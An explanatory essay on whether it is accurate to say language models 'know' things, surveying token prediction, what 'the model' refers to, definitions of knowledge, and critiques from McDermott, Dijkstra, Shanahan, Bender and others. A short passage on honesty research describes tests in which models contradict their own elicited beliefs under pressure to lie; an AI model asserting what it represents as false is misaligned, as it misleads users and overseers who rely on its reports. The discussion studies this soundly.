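# Anthropomorphism objections to saying that language models "know" things

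## What does it mean to say that a language model knows something?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who build, study or report on them often use verbs that ordinarily describe a mind, such as "know", "believe", "think" and "understand". A typical sentence is "The model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it says Sydney." Critics in computer science, linguistics and cognitive science object that such talk is loose, misleading or false. Defenders reply that people have long spoken this way about thermostats and databases without harm. Much of the dispute depends on what "the model" refers to and what it takes to know something.

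### What a language model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with three numbers. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

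P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

To predict the next token, the network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at a given position. After "baseball", for instance, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. A last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) trace the phrase "Michael Jordan plays" through these steps. Attention carries the feature for "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", later steps combine the two names and retrieve the stored association with basketball, and attention carries that association to the final position, where "basketball" becomes a likely continuation. "The capital of Australia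 is" presumably leads to "Canberra" by a similar route.

The network outputs only a probability for each possible next token. A separate procedure picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.15. A program that always picks the most likely token will print "Canberra" every time. A program that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will print "Sydney" about 15% of the time, using the same network. So one possible explanation for a wrong answer about Australia's capital is chance, with no deception involved.

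Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine all these computations. During pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to better predict each next token. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), developers usually then train the network on examples of requests with suitable responses, and after that on human rankings of its answers, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Developers train many recent models further to produce a string of intermediate "reasoning" tokens before the answer.

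The network still continues a text, but the text is now laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the network supplies the assistant's lines. A company that sells the result also surrounds the network with ordinary software that can place instructions before the user's words, run a web search or a calculator, and paste the results into the text that the network continues.

### Which thing is supposed to know

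"The model" can mean the trained network alone (the bare model), the character whose lines the network fills in (the assistant), or the whole product, including its instructions, search and other tools (the deployed system). The difference between the bare model and the system around it is central to Shanahan's warning against the word "know" in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022).

The sentence "The model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it said Sydney" means different things depending on what "the model" refers to. If it refers to the bare model, the sentence means that the numerical weights link Australia to Canberra, but the output was "Sydney". If it refers to the deployed system, the sentence might describe a chatbot whose search tool fetched a correct page about Canberra but whose reply named Sydney. An engineer would look for the fault in different places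 in these two cases. If it refers to the assistant, the sentence sounds like a remark about a person who has learned a fact and is telling someone otherwise.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend this last way of talking. They compare the network to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. In one of their examples, a network writes about Linda, who does not know that her former colleague David wants the job she is applying for. The network had to keep track of David's ambitions to write the scene, so Linda's ignorance is not the network's. Marks and colleagues conclude that ascribing beliefs to the network may be "fraught" but that ascribing them to characters, including the assistant, is sensible. *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open how completely this account describes AI assistants. It also leaves a philosophical gap, because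 a detective in a novel knows who committed the crime only within the novel, and readers of the Canberra sentence probably take it to mean more than knowledge within a story.

When someone says that a model knows one thing but "it" says another, "the model" and "it" may refer to different things. A novelist who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can write a schoolboy who says it is Sydney, and neither of them is lying. If the network resembles the novelist and the assistant resembles the schoolboy, then the network has the knowledge and the assistant makes the statement, so the two don't conflict.

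Philosophers have drawn finer distinctions about what the "model" is. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation, one with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model in the abstract because it is a mathematical function that does not change during a conversation, and because its behaviour varies wildly between contexts. By their account, he also rejects the hardware, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California while a single server handles many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin lean towards the model as it runs in a single conversation, though they take seriously two further views based on personas.

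A language model's weights encode the association between Canberra and the capital of Australia, which is available in every conversation. For this fact, it therefore matters little whether "the model" means the network itself or the network as used in one conversation. The distinction matters more for a fact that a user mentions in passing, such as the town where she was born. Unless the product has some memory that carries over, that fact is available only in that conversation, and "the model knows where she was born" would be a poor description of the network that thousands of other people are using at the same moment.

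### What "know" requires

In English, one can "know" a fact, how to ride a bicycle, or a person or place. A language model has never been to Canberra, so it does not know the city as residents do. It might more easily count as knowing how to do something, since it can produce correct and relevant sentences about Australian government. The Canberra sentence is about knowing a fact, the kind of knowledge that philosophers have tried hardest to define.

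*The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition of knowledge, which has three conditions. The claim must be true, so nobody can know that Sydney is the capital of Australia, however sure they feel. The person must also believe the claim, and the belief must be justified, which rules out lucky guesses. Most philosophers think these conditions are necessary but not sufficient together, because of the kind of case that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. For example, a man sees a perfect robot dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there, and a real dog happens to be lying out of sight nearby. His belief is true and justified, but he seems to have been right by luck rather than to have known.

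The truth condition is easy to apply to the Canberra sentence. The belief condition is much harder, and some uses of "know" seem to require little beyond true belief. A teacher who wants to find out how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria would naturally count those who write "Vienna", without asking about their reasons. Some philosophers accept this as a lightweight sense of the word, while others call it loose talk. Applied to a single occasion, though, the teacher's test gives the wrong result for the Canberra sentence, since a pupil who writes "Sydney" gets no mark. The sentence makes sense only if "know" allows for knowing the answer and still giving a wrong one. People can do this when they blurt something out or lie. But an observer who says a boy knew the answer all along has evidence, such as his correct answer yesterday or his reason for lying today. A writer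 who says the same of a model needs comparable evidence.

Two weaker notions of knowledge don't require the model to be aware of anything. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) distinguishes the beliefs a model has from the knowledge it contains, which may be knowledge only for the people who consult it, as with a shelf of reference books. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes tacit knowledge, a concept from the philosopher Martin Davies. On this proposal, what a model knows depends on internal structures that explain its behaviour and that researchers could alter to change that behaviour.

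### Four objections under one name

Anthropomorphism is the ascription of human traits, such as thought or feeling, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats it mainly as an act of interpretation, and applies the word whether or not the facts about the system justify that interpretation. In the paper's example, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", even the verb "says" presents the program as a speaker. Calling the Canberra sentence anthropomorphic therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. Critics need a further reason, and they have at least four, which they often give in the same paragraph.

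The bluntest objection is that it is false to say a language model knows something. According to this argument, knowing requires believing, and a network that computes token probabilities believes nothing, so it does not know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, whatever it prints. Millière and Buckner describe the default sceptical view as the charge of a category error, which means applying a concept to the wrong sort of thing, like asking what the number seven weighs. They also warn against reaching that conclusion through the "redescription fallacy", which is to assume that because developers trained the network to predict tokens, it does nothing else. Knowing what training rewards is not enough to establish what the trained network does internally to predict tokens, which takes investigation.

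Experts disagree about whether language models know anything. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, about the models of 2024. Among the philosophers, 54% said the models know nothing and 11% said they know something; among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. The groups were small. They also favoured different definitions of knowledge, so some of the gap may reflect what they mean by "know" rather than different views of the models.

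That possibility leads to a separate complaint, that the sentence is too loose to test. Fierro and colleagues find that researchers use "knowledge" "somewhat haphazardly", and they mention a model that may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a reworded version of the same prompt with Hamburg. A model that switches between Canberra and Sydney in the same way knows the capital of Australia if one correct answer is enough, but not if it has to answer every paraphrase correctly. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) gives the most common definition in the field, on which a model knows a fact if it can answer the matching question correctly, but "can" leaves open how consistently it must do so. A writer can meet this complaint by stating a test, though that will not persuade anyone who thinks the sentence is false because networks have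 no beliefs.

A third worry is that the Canberra sentence takes for granted that something in a network counts as belief or knowledge, which is a question for research. It implies that the model had settled knowledge when it gave the wrong answer, but the answer may have come from a random draw, or from two competing associations, neither of which was the model's "real" view. Freire and colleagues note that experts also use such language and so end up "begging the question". An argument in *Are language models rational?* (2024) is an example. Its premises are that language models know a lot about the world and that knowing something means believing it, and its conclusion is that language models have beliefs. The argument is valid, but anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the first premise for the same reasons. The paper does distinguish a model's knowing something from people's learning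 it by using the model, but a sceptic will say that there is evidence only for the second.

Finally, the sentence may mislead even if it is true. A reader may infer that the model decided to deceive, that it could notice its own mistake, or that it has the rest of what an informed person knows about Australia. Freire and colleagues cite critics who call even a limited attribution of human-like knowledge "misguided and downright dangerous" because it distorts people's sense of the technology's limits. Unlike the objection that the sentence is false, this is a claim about readers, and only evidence about readers can support it. A false sentence may also mislead nobody, as when people complain that their printer hates them but don't treat it as if it had feelings.

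All four objections bear on honesty research, which tests whether a model's statements match what the model itself represents as true, and tries to make them match. The field needs some contrast between what a model says and what it knows, because without one it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake when both produce the same answer, such as "Sydney". Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes their own test as eliciting a model's beliefs and then checking whether the model contradicts them under pressure to lie. Larger models turned out to be more accurate but no more honest, a result that can't be stated without separating accuracy from honesty. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as an assertion that the model believes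 to be false, but acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something.

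## Why do computer scientists warn against the word?

Computer scientists warned one another about mental verbs such as "know" and "understand" long before language models existed. They first objected to the names that programmers gave to parts of their own programs.

### Names that assume the result

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) criticised his own field for using what he called wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic here is an easily remembered name for part of a program. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's later explained that such a name is wishful when it describes what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does.

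McDermott's example was a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The name doesn't change how the computer runs the loop, but a person reading the code sees the conclusion that the program understands something before seeing any evidence for it. McDermott wrote that the researcher is therefore "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, himself most of all. His remedy was to rename the loop "G0034" and then try to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

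McDermott applied the same test to stored facts. A program of the period might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second node G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* points out that the HAPPINESS node has nothing inside it either. Everything a reader thought the program knew about happiness came from the reader's own understanding of two English words.

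The Canberra sentence differs from these cases in that nobody put a routine called KNOW in the network. People use the verb after seeing what the trained model does, so they at least have some behaviour to point to. But the renaming test still works. Suppose a writer has to say that the model "G0034s" that Canberra is the capital. The writer has a finding only if they can add evidence that doesn't depend on the verb, such as that the model answered "Canberra" to nineteen of twenty rewordings of the question, and "Sydney" only after a user insisted on it. McDermott wrote that the researcher begs the question "until proven innocent", so he left room for such proof.

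Mitchell found the habit in how companies describe finished systems. IBM wrote on its website that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages", and a lead researcher on the Go-playing program AlphaGo said that it "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game. She argues that even if engineers know this is shorthand, the public and the press don't have their background, and the shorthand can also unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. She gives examples of the wording but no measurement of its effect on either group.

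Mitchell also applies the point to the names of tests. Researchers named one popular benchmark the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and when programs beat the human scores on such tests, headlines announced that computers had become better than people at reading. Mitchell replied that the tests covered narrow versions of these skills and that programs could exploit statistical shortcuts in the questions. Language models have improved enormously since she wrote, but her point about names doesn't depend on the systems being weak. A high score on a test with "understanding" in its title is evidence of understanding only if someone has separately shown that the test measures it.

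Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use "suggestive definition" for the practice of coining a technical term that already has an everyday meaning, which brings in connotations without arguing for them. Their examples include "reading comprehension" for a task and "thought vectors" for part of a model. They accept that such words can be a source of ideas when authors qualify them properly, but they describe two lasting harms. After one group has given a suggestive word a technical meaning, every later paper will confuse its readers, whether it adopts the word or replaces it. Giving an easier problem the name of an unsolved one can also hide a field's lack of progress. "Language understanding" was once a grand challenge of AI, and by 2018 it could mean accurate predictions on a particular dataset. "Knowledge" could be diluted in the same way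 if it came to mean a score on a set of trivia questions.

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of the study of programming, complains in *The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983) about hearing of programs "knowing things" and believing things to be true, and he calls it naive to think such language harmless. His main reason was that it leads programmers to picture a program as somebody doing things, so they follow it through time, one run after another, when there are far too many possible runs to check. Dijkstra wanted them to treat the program as a mathematical object and prove what holds for all its runs. That reason has little force for language models, because no programmer writes the weights and nobody can currently prove from them that a chatbot will always answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital.

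His more general reason applies much better to language models. In *On anthropomorphism in science*, a talk to philosophers, Dijkstra (1985) argued that any likeness between a person and a thing is negligible compared with the differences, and that once we describe the thing in human terms, we lose control over which human connotations come along. In his mocking history of physics, stones fall because they want to reach the centre of the earth, and heavy stones are heavier because they are more eager. When Galileo discovers that heavy stones fall no faster, the explanation becomes that they are also lazier. The explanation fits every result because its defenders can always add another human trait. A careless defender of the Canberra sentence can do the same: if the model answers "Canberra", it knows; if it answers "Sydney", it knows and is lying; if it answers "Sydney" every time, it knows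 and is determined to lie. Saying that the model knows is informative only if some pattern of answers would count against it.

Dijkstra thought anthropomorphism was a hard habit to break. He described a hundred scientists at the Dutch academy of sciences watching a film of an amoeba dividing and sighing with relief when the two halves finally separated. In the 1983 essay, he caught himself calling the trees outside "restless".

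### Alice, Bob and BOT

Users can anthropomorphize a chatbot without the flattering names that McDermott's programmers had to supply, because its output is already in sentences. As Freire and colleagues observe, people ordinarily take sentences as expressions of someone's beliefs and intentions. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, therefore recommends that people repeatedly remind themselves of what a language model does, starting with what it means to ask a bare model a question.

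Shanahan considers how a bare model would complete three prompts. It will probably follow "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". To a person these are very different, because Armstrong really walked on the Moon, Frodo's return is a fact only within Tolkien's fiction, and the little star is hardly even a fictional object. Shanahan argues that the model's task is the same each time, which is to predict the most likely next words given the distribution of words in a vast body of public text. By this account, someone who types "The capital of Australia is" into a bare model is, in an important sense, asking how English texts tend to continue, and asking about Australian geography only indirectly.

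Shanahan then compares two conversations. Alice asks Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model, the same question and gets the same answer. Alice could reasonably remark that both Bob and BOT knew. He asks whether "knew" means the same thing in the two cases.

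Bob understands that Alice has asked him a question and that his answer will affect what she believes. He knows a good deal about her and chooses his reply to tell her what she wants to find out. He can also check a claim in many ways, such as looking for himself, consulting a book, asking someone better informed, or arguing it out with a friend. With BOT, software hidden from Alice places some text before her question. This text introduces a conversation between a user and a "clever and knowledgeable" AI agent and gives a few sample answers. The network then continues the combined text with a likely next line. Shanahan concludes that BOT has no communicative intent, a point he takes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, and that it does not know that anyone is asking.

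Shanahan then argues that the bare model "doesn't 'really' know anything". It predicts sequences of words. Some of those sequences state facts, but that matters only to the people who wrote the training text or who read the output; the model doesn't treat factual sentences differently. He allows that the model may know which words tend to follow which, but says that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda, and that confusing them is a "profound category mistake". To illustrate the difference, he contrasts knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" with knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which isn't a thought.

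The nursery rhyme shows that knowing which words are likely to come next is different from knowing geography. It doesn't show that a model with the first kind of knowledge must lack the second. Training might have produced some internal representation of geography because that helps predict words. Shanahan anticipates this objection and replies that, whatever mechanisms training has produced, the bare model has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words and cannot test them against the agreement of other speakers. He accepts that the model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but says that "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech.

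Shanahan is less strict about the larger system around the model. He sees no category mistake in asking whether a whole dialogue system has beliefs, though his answer for BOT is still no. He requires that a system be able to revise its beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from the world we share. A system that regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected its predictions would come closer. One that accepts images might still say "dog" because there is a kennel in the picture, but talk of belief would be less of a problem if it checked its guesses about images and retrained itself on its mistakes. He also considers SayCan, a robot system in which a language model proposes steps, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge which steps are possible. Even here he advises caution, because the robot uses language in so few of the ways people do.

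Shanahan's treatment of further training is less convincing. Raters who prefer politically neutral answers can change how a model completes a sentence about a controversial politician. Shanahan says that this only modifies the question, from which words are most likely to follow to which words *that users and raters would approve of* are most likely to follow. Developers now also reward models for answers that a program can verify, a method that *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) lists among the recent sources of progress. In Shanahan's formula, the question becomes which words *that a checker would mark as correct* are most likely to follow. Correctness is now part of what the model has learned to predict, at least for mathematics and code, so it is harder to maintain that the difference between right and wrong answers matters only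 to human readers.

### What Shanahan said he meant

When Shanahan writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means roughly that it isn't always appropriate to speak of belief in connection with what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a human said the same thing. Many readers took him to mean that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is merely a next-token predictor. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading and regrets some of his wording. He says he follows the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who studied how people use words, and dislikes claims about what a thing "really is".

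The clarification also turns the larger systems into a scale, along which "belief" needs fewer and fewer caveats. The bare model is at the bottom, a passive function that does nothing until someone builds it into a program. The simple chatbot comes next, followed by systems that take in images, systems that fetch web pages or run code, and finally systems that control a robot or a figure in a virtual world. Shanahan says the word's "natural home" is talk about living, active people and other animals, and each step up the scale brings a system closer to it. In his example, a person asked whether a pot is full of water can go over, look in and answer according to what they find, which a simple chatbot can't do.

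This objection is much milder than the one people usually attribute to Shanahan. A writer who cites the original paper as proof that models know nothing is relying on a position he has disowned. Many assistants now search the web, read images and run code, which puts them well above BOT on his scale, so "the assistant knows" needs fewer caveats than it did when he wrote about BOT in 2022. He even considers it perfectly natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", but he denies that the word applies in its full sense to a simple chatbot.

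The pot of water is a more obvious standard for beliefs about things in front of you than for knowledge. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have never checked. They read it or heard it in school. Shanahan would probably answer that they could check, and that they learned what checking is by living among other people. That is a real difference from a bare model, but how much it should matter for a fact that nearly everyone learns second-hand is open to argument, and his appeal to the word's original use does not settle it.

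### Does predicting tokens rule out knowing?

One argument that is still popular, though Shanahan disowns it, is that a language model doesn't know anything because it only predicts the next token. The problem is the word "only", and Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy.

One true description of a process seldom excludes another. A chess program that castles is also doing arithmetic and switching transistors. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) ask why critics who call a language model "just" a next-token predictor stop at tokens. At a lower level the network only crunches numbers, so one could equally say that it is "just" a number cruncher and doesn't predict words at all. Critics can reply that "next-token predictor" is the better description because training rewards and penalises the network according to the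 tokens it predicts. Downes and colleagues accept this, but argue that the same sort of reasoning supports describing the network at a level a little above token prediction.

A second difficulty is that predicting tokens can require almost any kind of knowledge. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives the example of a page from a geometry text with one token missing, the name of a point. The surrounding paragraph doesn't make clear which point the author means, but a reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be nearly certain. The paper concludes that a system very good at predicting tokens "necessarily has some sort of understanding". The example doesn't quite prove that, since a network might have memorised the page, and "some sort of" covers a wide range. But it does show that predicting a single token can depend on knowledge of both the subject and the earlier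 text.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) defends experiments on model behaviour against the objection that models just predict tokens. It argues that token prediction explains how a model produces a pattern in its answers, but that researchers can still measure the pattern and couldn't have predicted it from the mechanism. A person could understand every step of next-token prediction and still not know whether a particular chatbot will keep saying "Canberra" after a user tells it three times that Australia's capital is Sydney.

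A model can be described both as predicting tokens and as knowing things, but the compatibility of these descriptions isn't evidence that it knows anything. The description in terms of knowledge has to be useful in its own right. "The model has learned that Canberra is the capital" would be useful if it led us to expect, for example, that the model will place the Australian parliament in Canberra, give the same answer in French, and notice the error in a paragraph that calls Sydney the capital. If those expectations fail, the description is a poor one for that reason, not because models predict tokens.

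Shanahan is right that a bare model in use can't check anything, and this claim doesn't depend on the word "only". His further claim, that the internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth", is more doubtful. People who had observed the world wrote much of the training text, so a network might learn from it to represent true and false sentences differently. Whether it has done so has to be tested by experiment.

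### When a definition becomes an alibi

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that defining "know" narrowly and continuing to use it can make things worse. They coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word that still evokes its familiar meaning, while being able to deny that meaning by pointing to the technical definition.

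One of their examples is "reasoning". Despite its title, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which introduced a method in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". Later systems offer a setting called `enable_Thinking`, which makes the model produce longer text before it answers and is a close modern equivalent of a loop called UNDERSTAND. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the same vocabulary. It argues that people who call the intermediate text a "thinking trace" expect it to show how the model reached its answer, and that this expectation has led to questionable research.

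Most words have several related meanings, and usually this is innocent. LaCroix and colleagues call the ambiguity "strategic" when it has foreseeable effects and institutions reward it. This applies whatever the speaker intends, so they are not accusing everyone who talks this way of dishonesty. A narrow definition helps a paper get through review, and the everyday word helps it get newspaper coverage. Their list of similar terms includes "beliefs" and "honesty".

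"Know" easily fits this pattern. A hypothetical paper titled "Language Models Know the Truth but Hide It" might define a model as "knowing" an answer if a simple classifier, trained on the network's internal activations, picks out the correct answer more often than the model's written replies do. Readers of the title would conclude that chatbots lie. If a critic objected, the researchers would answer that they meant only the technical definition. On this account, that is glosslighting even if they are sincere.

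So it is not obvious how an honest definition could escape the charge. The charge doesn't require bad faith, and LaCroix and colleagues complain specifically about retreating to a definition. They are also not satisfied by scare quotes, or by footnotes in which authors say they use words like "thought" and "deception" without implying any equivalence with humans.

Researchers can use McDermott's test to avoid making claims they would later have to retreat from. They replace "know" with its definition everywhere, including the title and the conclusion, and check whether the paper still supports what it claims. The imaginary title becomes "A Classifier Recovers Correct Answers That Language Models Do Not Print", which is true but less exciting, and "hide" is gone because nothing in the definition supported it. If the paper's conclusions still hold after the replacement, the researchers have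 nothing to take back. For example, the statement "the model knew the answer in 83% of cases, meaning that it answered at least nine of ten rewordings correctly" would pass.

Whether the word misleads also depends on the audience. LaCroix and colleagues quote the view that specialist terms do no harm among specialists but cause trouble when used without their context. A definition in a paper helps only the people who read it, so the same study could be harmless at a conference and misleading in a press release. Repeating the definition in the press release or choosing another verb would fix this.

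The charge of manipulation risks proving too much. Physicists gave "force" and "work" technical meanings that differ from the everyday ones, and nobody accuses them of manipulation. LaCroix and colleagues can answer that physicists gain little if the public confuses the two senses, whereas AI companies gain customers and investors. That distinction is fair, but it makes the charge depend on who profits and who misunderstands, and a definition can't establish either. They also object to "hallucination", partly because models produce text by "statistical token prediction", but that fact alone rules out very little. Their better reason is that hallucination is a disorder of perception, and a model that invents a citation isn't misperceiving anything.

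### Counting the human-sounding sentences

Ibrahim and Cheng have tried to measure how common such language is in research. They use AnthroScore, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024. It takes a sentence about a model or system, blanks out the words that refer to it, and has RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in blanks, estimate which pronoun would fit. The score for a sentence *s* about a thing *x* is:

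A(sₓ) = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

A score above zero means that a human pronoun fits the gap better than "it" does. For example, "The model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia" becomes "___ knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia". If RoBERTa gave "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.10 and "it" 0.05 (invented numbers), the ratio would be 0.40 to 0.05, or 8. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.1, so the sentence would count as anthropomorphic. For "The model assigns Canberra a probability of 0.80", the pronoun probabilities might be 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30, which gives a ratio of 0.1 and a score of about −2.3.

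Ibrahim and Cheng count an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scores above zero. Among 41,836 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Work on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates, and older topics such as syntax and semantics had the lowest. The high rate in interpretability matters for the dispute over "know" because interpretability researchers look inside networks for what a model represents.

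Their figures for more recent work are less certain. For 158,847 computer science preprints from 2023 and 2024, the text of the paper gives a rise from 34% to 40%, and for papers that mention language models a rise from just over 40% to 48%. But the chart of the same data has an axis that runs only from 12% to 30%, too low for those figures. The chart's caption probably doesn't explain the mismatch. It describes a stricter count, of abstracts with *more than* one anthropomorphic sentence, which would give lower percentages, but the ACL chart has the same caption and matches the text. Both the text and the chart show that the share is rising and is higher for papers on language models, but its actual level is unclear.

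AnthroScore also covers only part of the critics' complaint. It detects sentences that sound as if they were about a person, but not whether those sentences are false or misread. For example, "The model asks the user for a date of birth" might well score above zero, even though it would accurately describe what a chatbot printed.

Ibrahim and Cheng argue more broadly that the words reflect assumptions that narrow what researchers try. They discuss five: that human-like methods are the best way to train models, that safe models must reason about human values, that tests made for people are the right tests for models, that human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgments about intention, and that talking to a model is like talking to a person. They describe alternatives to each. For example, a model could carry out the intermediate steps of a problem in its internal vectors without turning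 each step into words.

These computer scientists don't want to abolish the human comparison, and they credit it with successes such as chain-of-thought prompting. Their evidence that it holds research back is mixed. The alternatives they recommend come from published work, so the prevailing vocabulary did not prevent those ideas, though it may have reduced their number. One of their examples of human-like thinking is the division of text into pieces of words, which they say usually follows human intuition, but this process can produce pieces like "appiness" that don't match anyone's intuition about English.

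Their fourth assumption applies most directly to the Canberra sentence. When a model prints something false, researchers who already call the behaviour "deception" will look for a motive and a concealed truth. Ibrahim and Cheng suggest studying such outputs as simulations of how people write, without assigning an intention to them. A researcher who did this would test whether "Sydney" becomes more likely when the preceding text resembles a quiz with careless contestants. Someone who has already decided that the model is lying is less likely to think of that experiment.

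## What do linguists and cognitive scientists say is missing?

Shanahan thinks "know" needs caveats when applied to a language model. Other critics think the Canberra sentence is false. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, imagine a model that answers "Manchester" when asked which city has the world's oldest train station. They accept the answer is right but say the model doesn't know what a train station is or remember any facts. They attribute the answer to the relevant words often occurring together in its training text.

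Explaining where a model's answer came from doesn't identify anything the model would need in order to know it. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff use "Justaism" for the habit of calling language models "just" something simple without specifying which capacity they lack. Some critics do specify one. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller say that models have no access to what words mean. Others say that models can't act, or that they have no intention to communicate.

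### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller describe two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent deep-sea octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the things A and B talk about, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. After a while it can predict how B will respond to almost any message. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

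O handles small talk well. When A invents a coconut catapult and sends the instructions, O can send back the kind of praise B usually gave, without any idea what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything outside the cable.

The story illustrates Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on form, the written or spoken shape of expressions, can't learn meaning, however much text it processes. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, and those intents usually concern things outside language. A language model receives only form, which doesn't determine those intents by itself. In their view, such a model could print "Canberra is the capital of Australia",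 but it couldn't know the fact that English speakers use that sentence to state.

The bear test was meant to show that the octopus, O, doesn't understand language. Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced nonsense when they gave it a similar plea for help, but current chatbots give usable advice. Bender and Koller can reply that the web has plenty of pages about bears, while O heard only two people chatting. But if the result depends on what text the system has seen, the test isn't evidence for or against understanding, and the argument has to rest on its premises.

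In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever (2025) attack the premise that a speaker needs contact with the things that words stand for. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history in a community rather than on what is in the speaker's head. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's example, a man can be completely wrong about who Kurt Gödel was and still use the name "Gödel" to refer to him. Cappelen and Dever can discuss the Tianzi mountains in China without ever having visited them. People who had dealings with Canberra wrote much of the text about it, and on this view that text connects a model to the city. Cappelen and Dever call it an "insane standard" to demand that a speaker be able to pick out a word's referent from a row of objects.

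In Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* (2024), Bender still held that a language pairs form with meaning, whereas a language model captures only the distribution of word forms. In her account, the output seems meaningful because readers interpret a text by imagining the mind behind it and asking what that mind was trying to communicate. They have to do the same with a chatbot's output, and it is then difficult to remember that there is no mind there.

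Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, puts more weight on what people do together. In one of her examples, a woman wondering whether to take her umbrella asks if it is raining, and her companion says yes. She takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and he objects that he didn't say that. His "yes" committed him to a claim about the weather, and they have to work out together whether it committed him to anything else. Bender concludes that communication is a joint activity, even when the writer and reader are far apart. She says machines aren't designed to be in relationships or to make meaning jointly.

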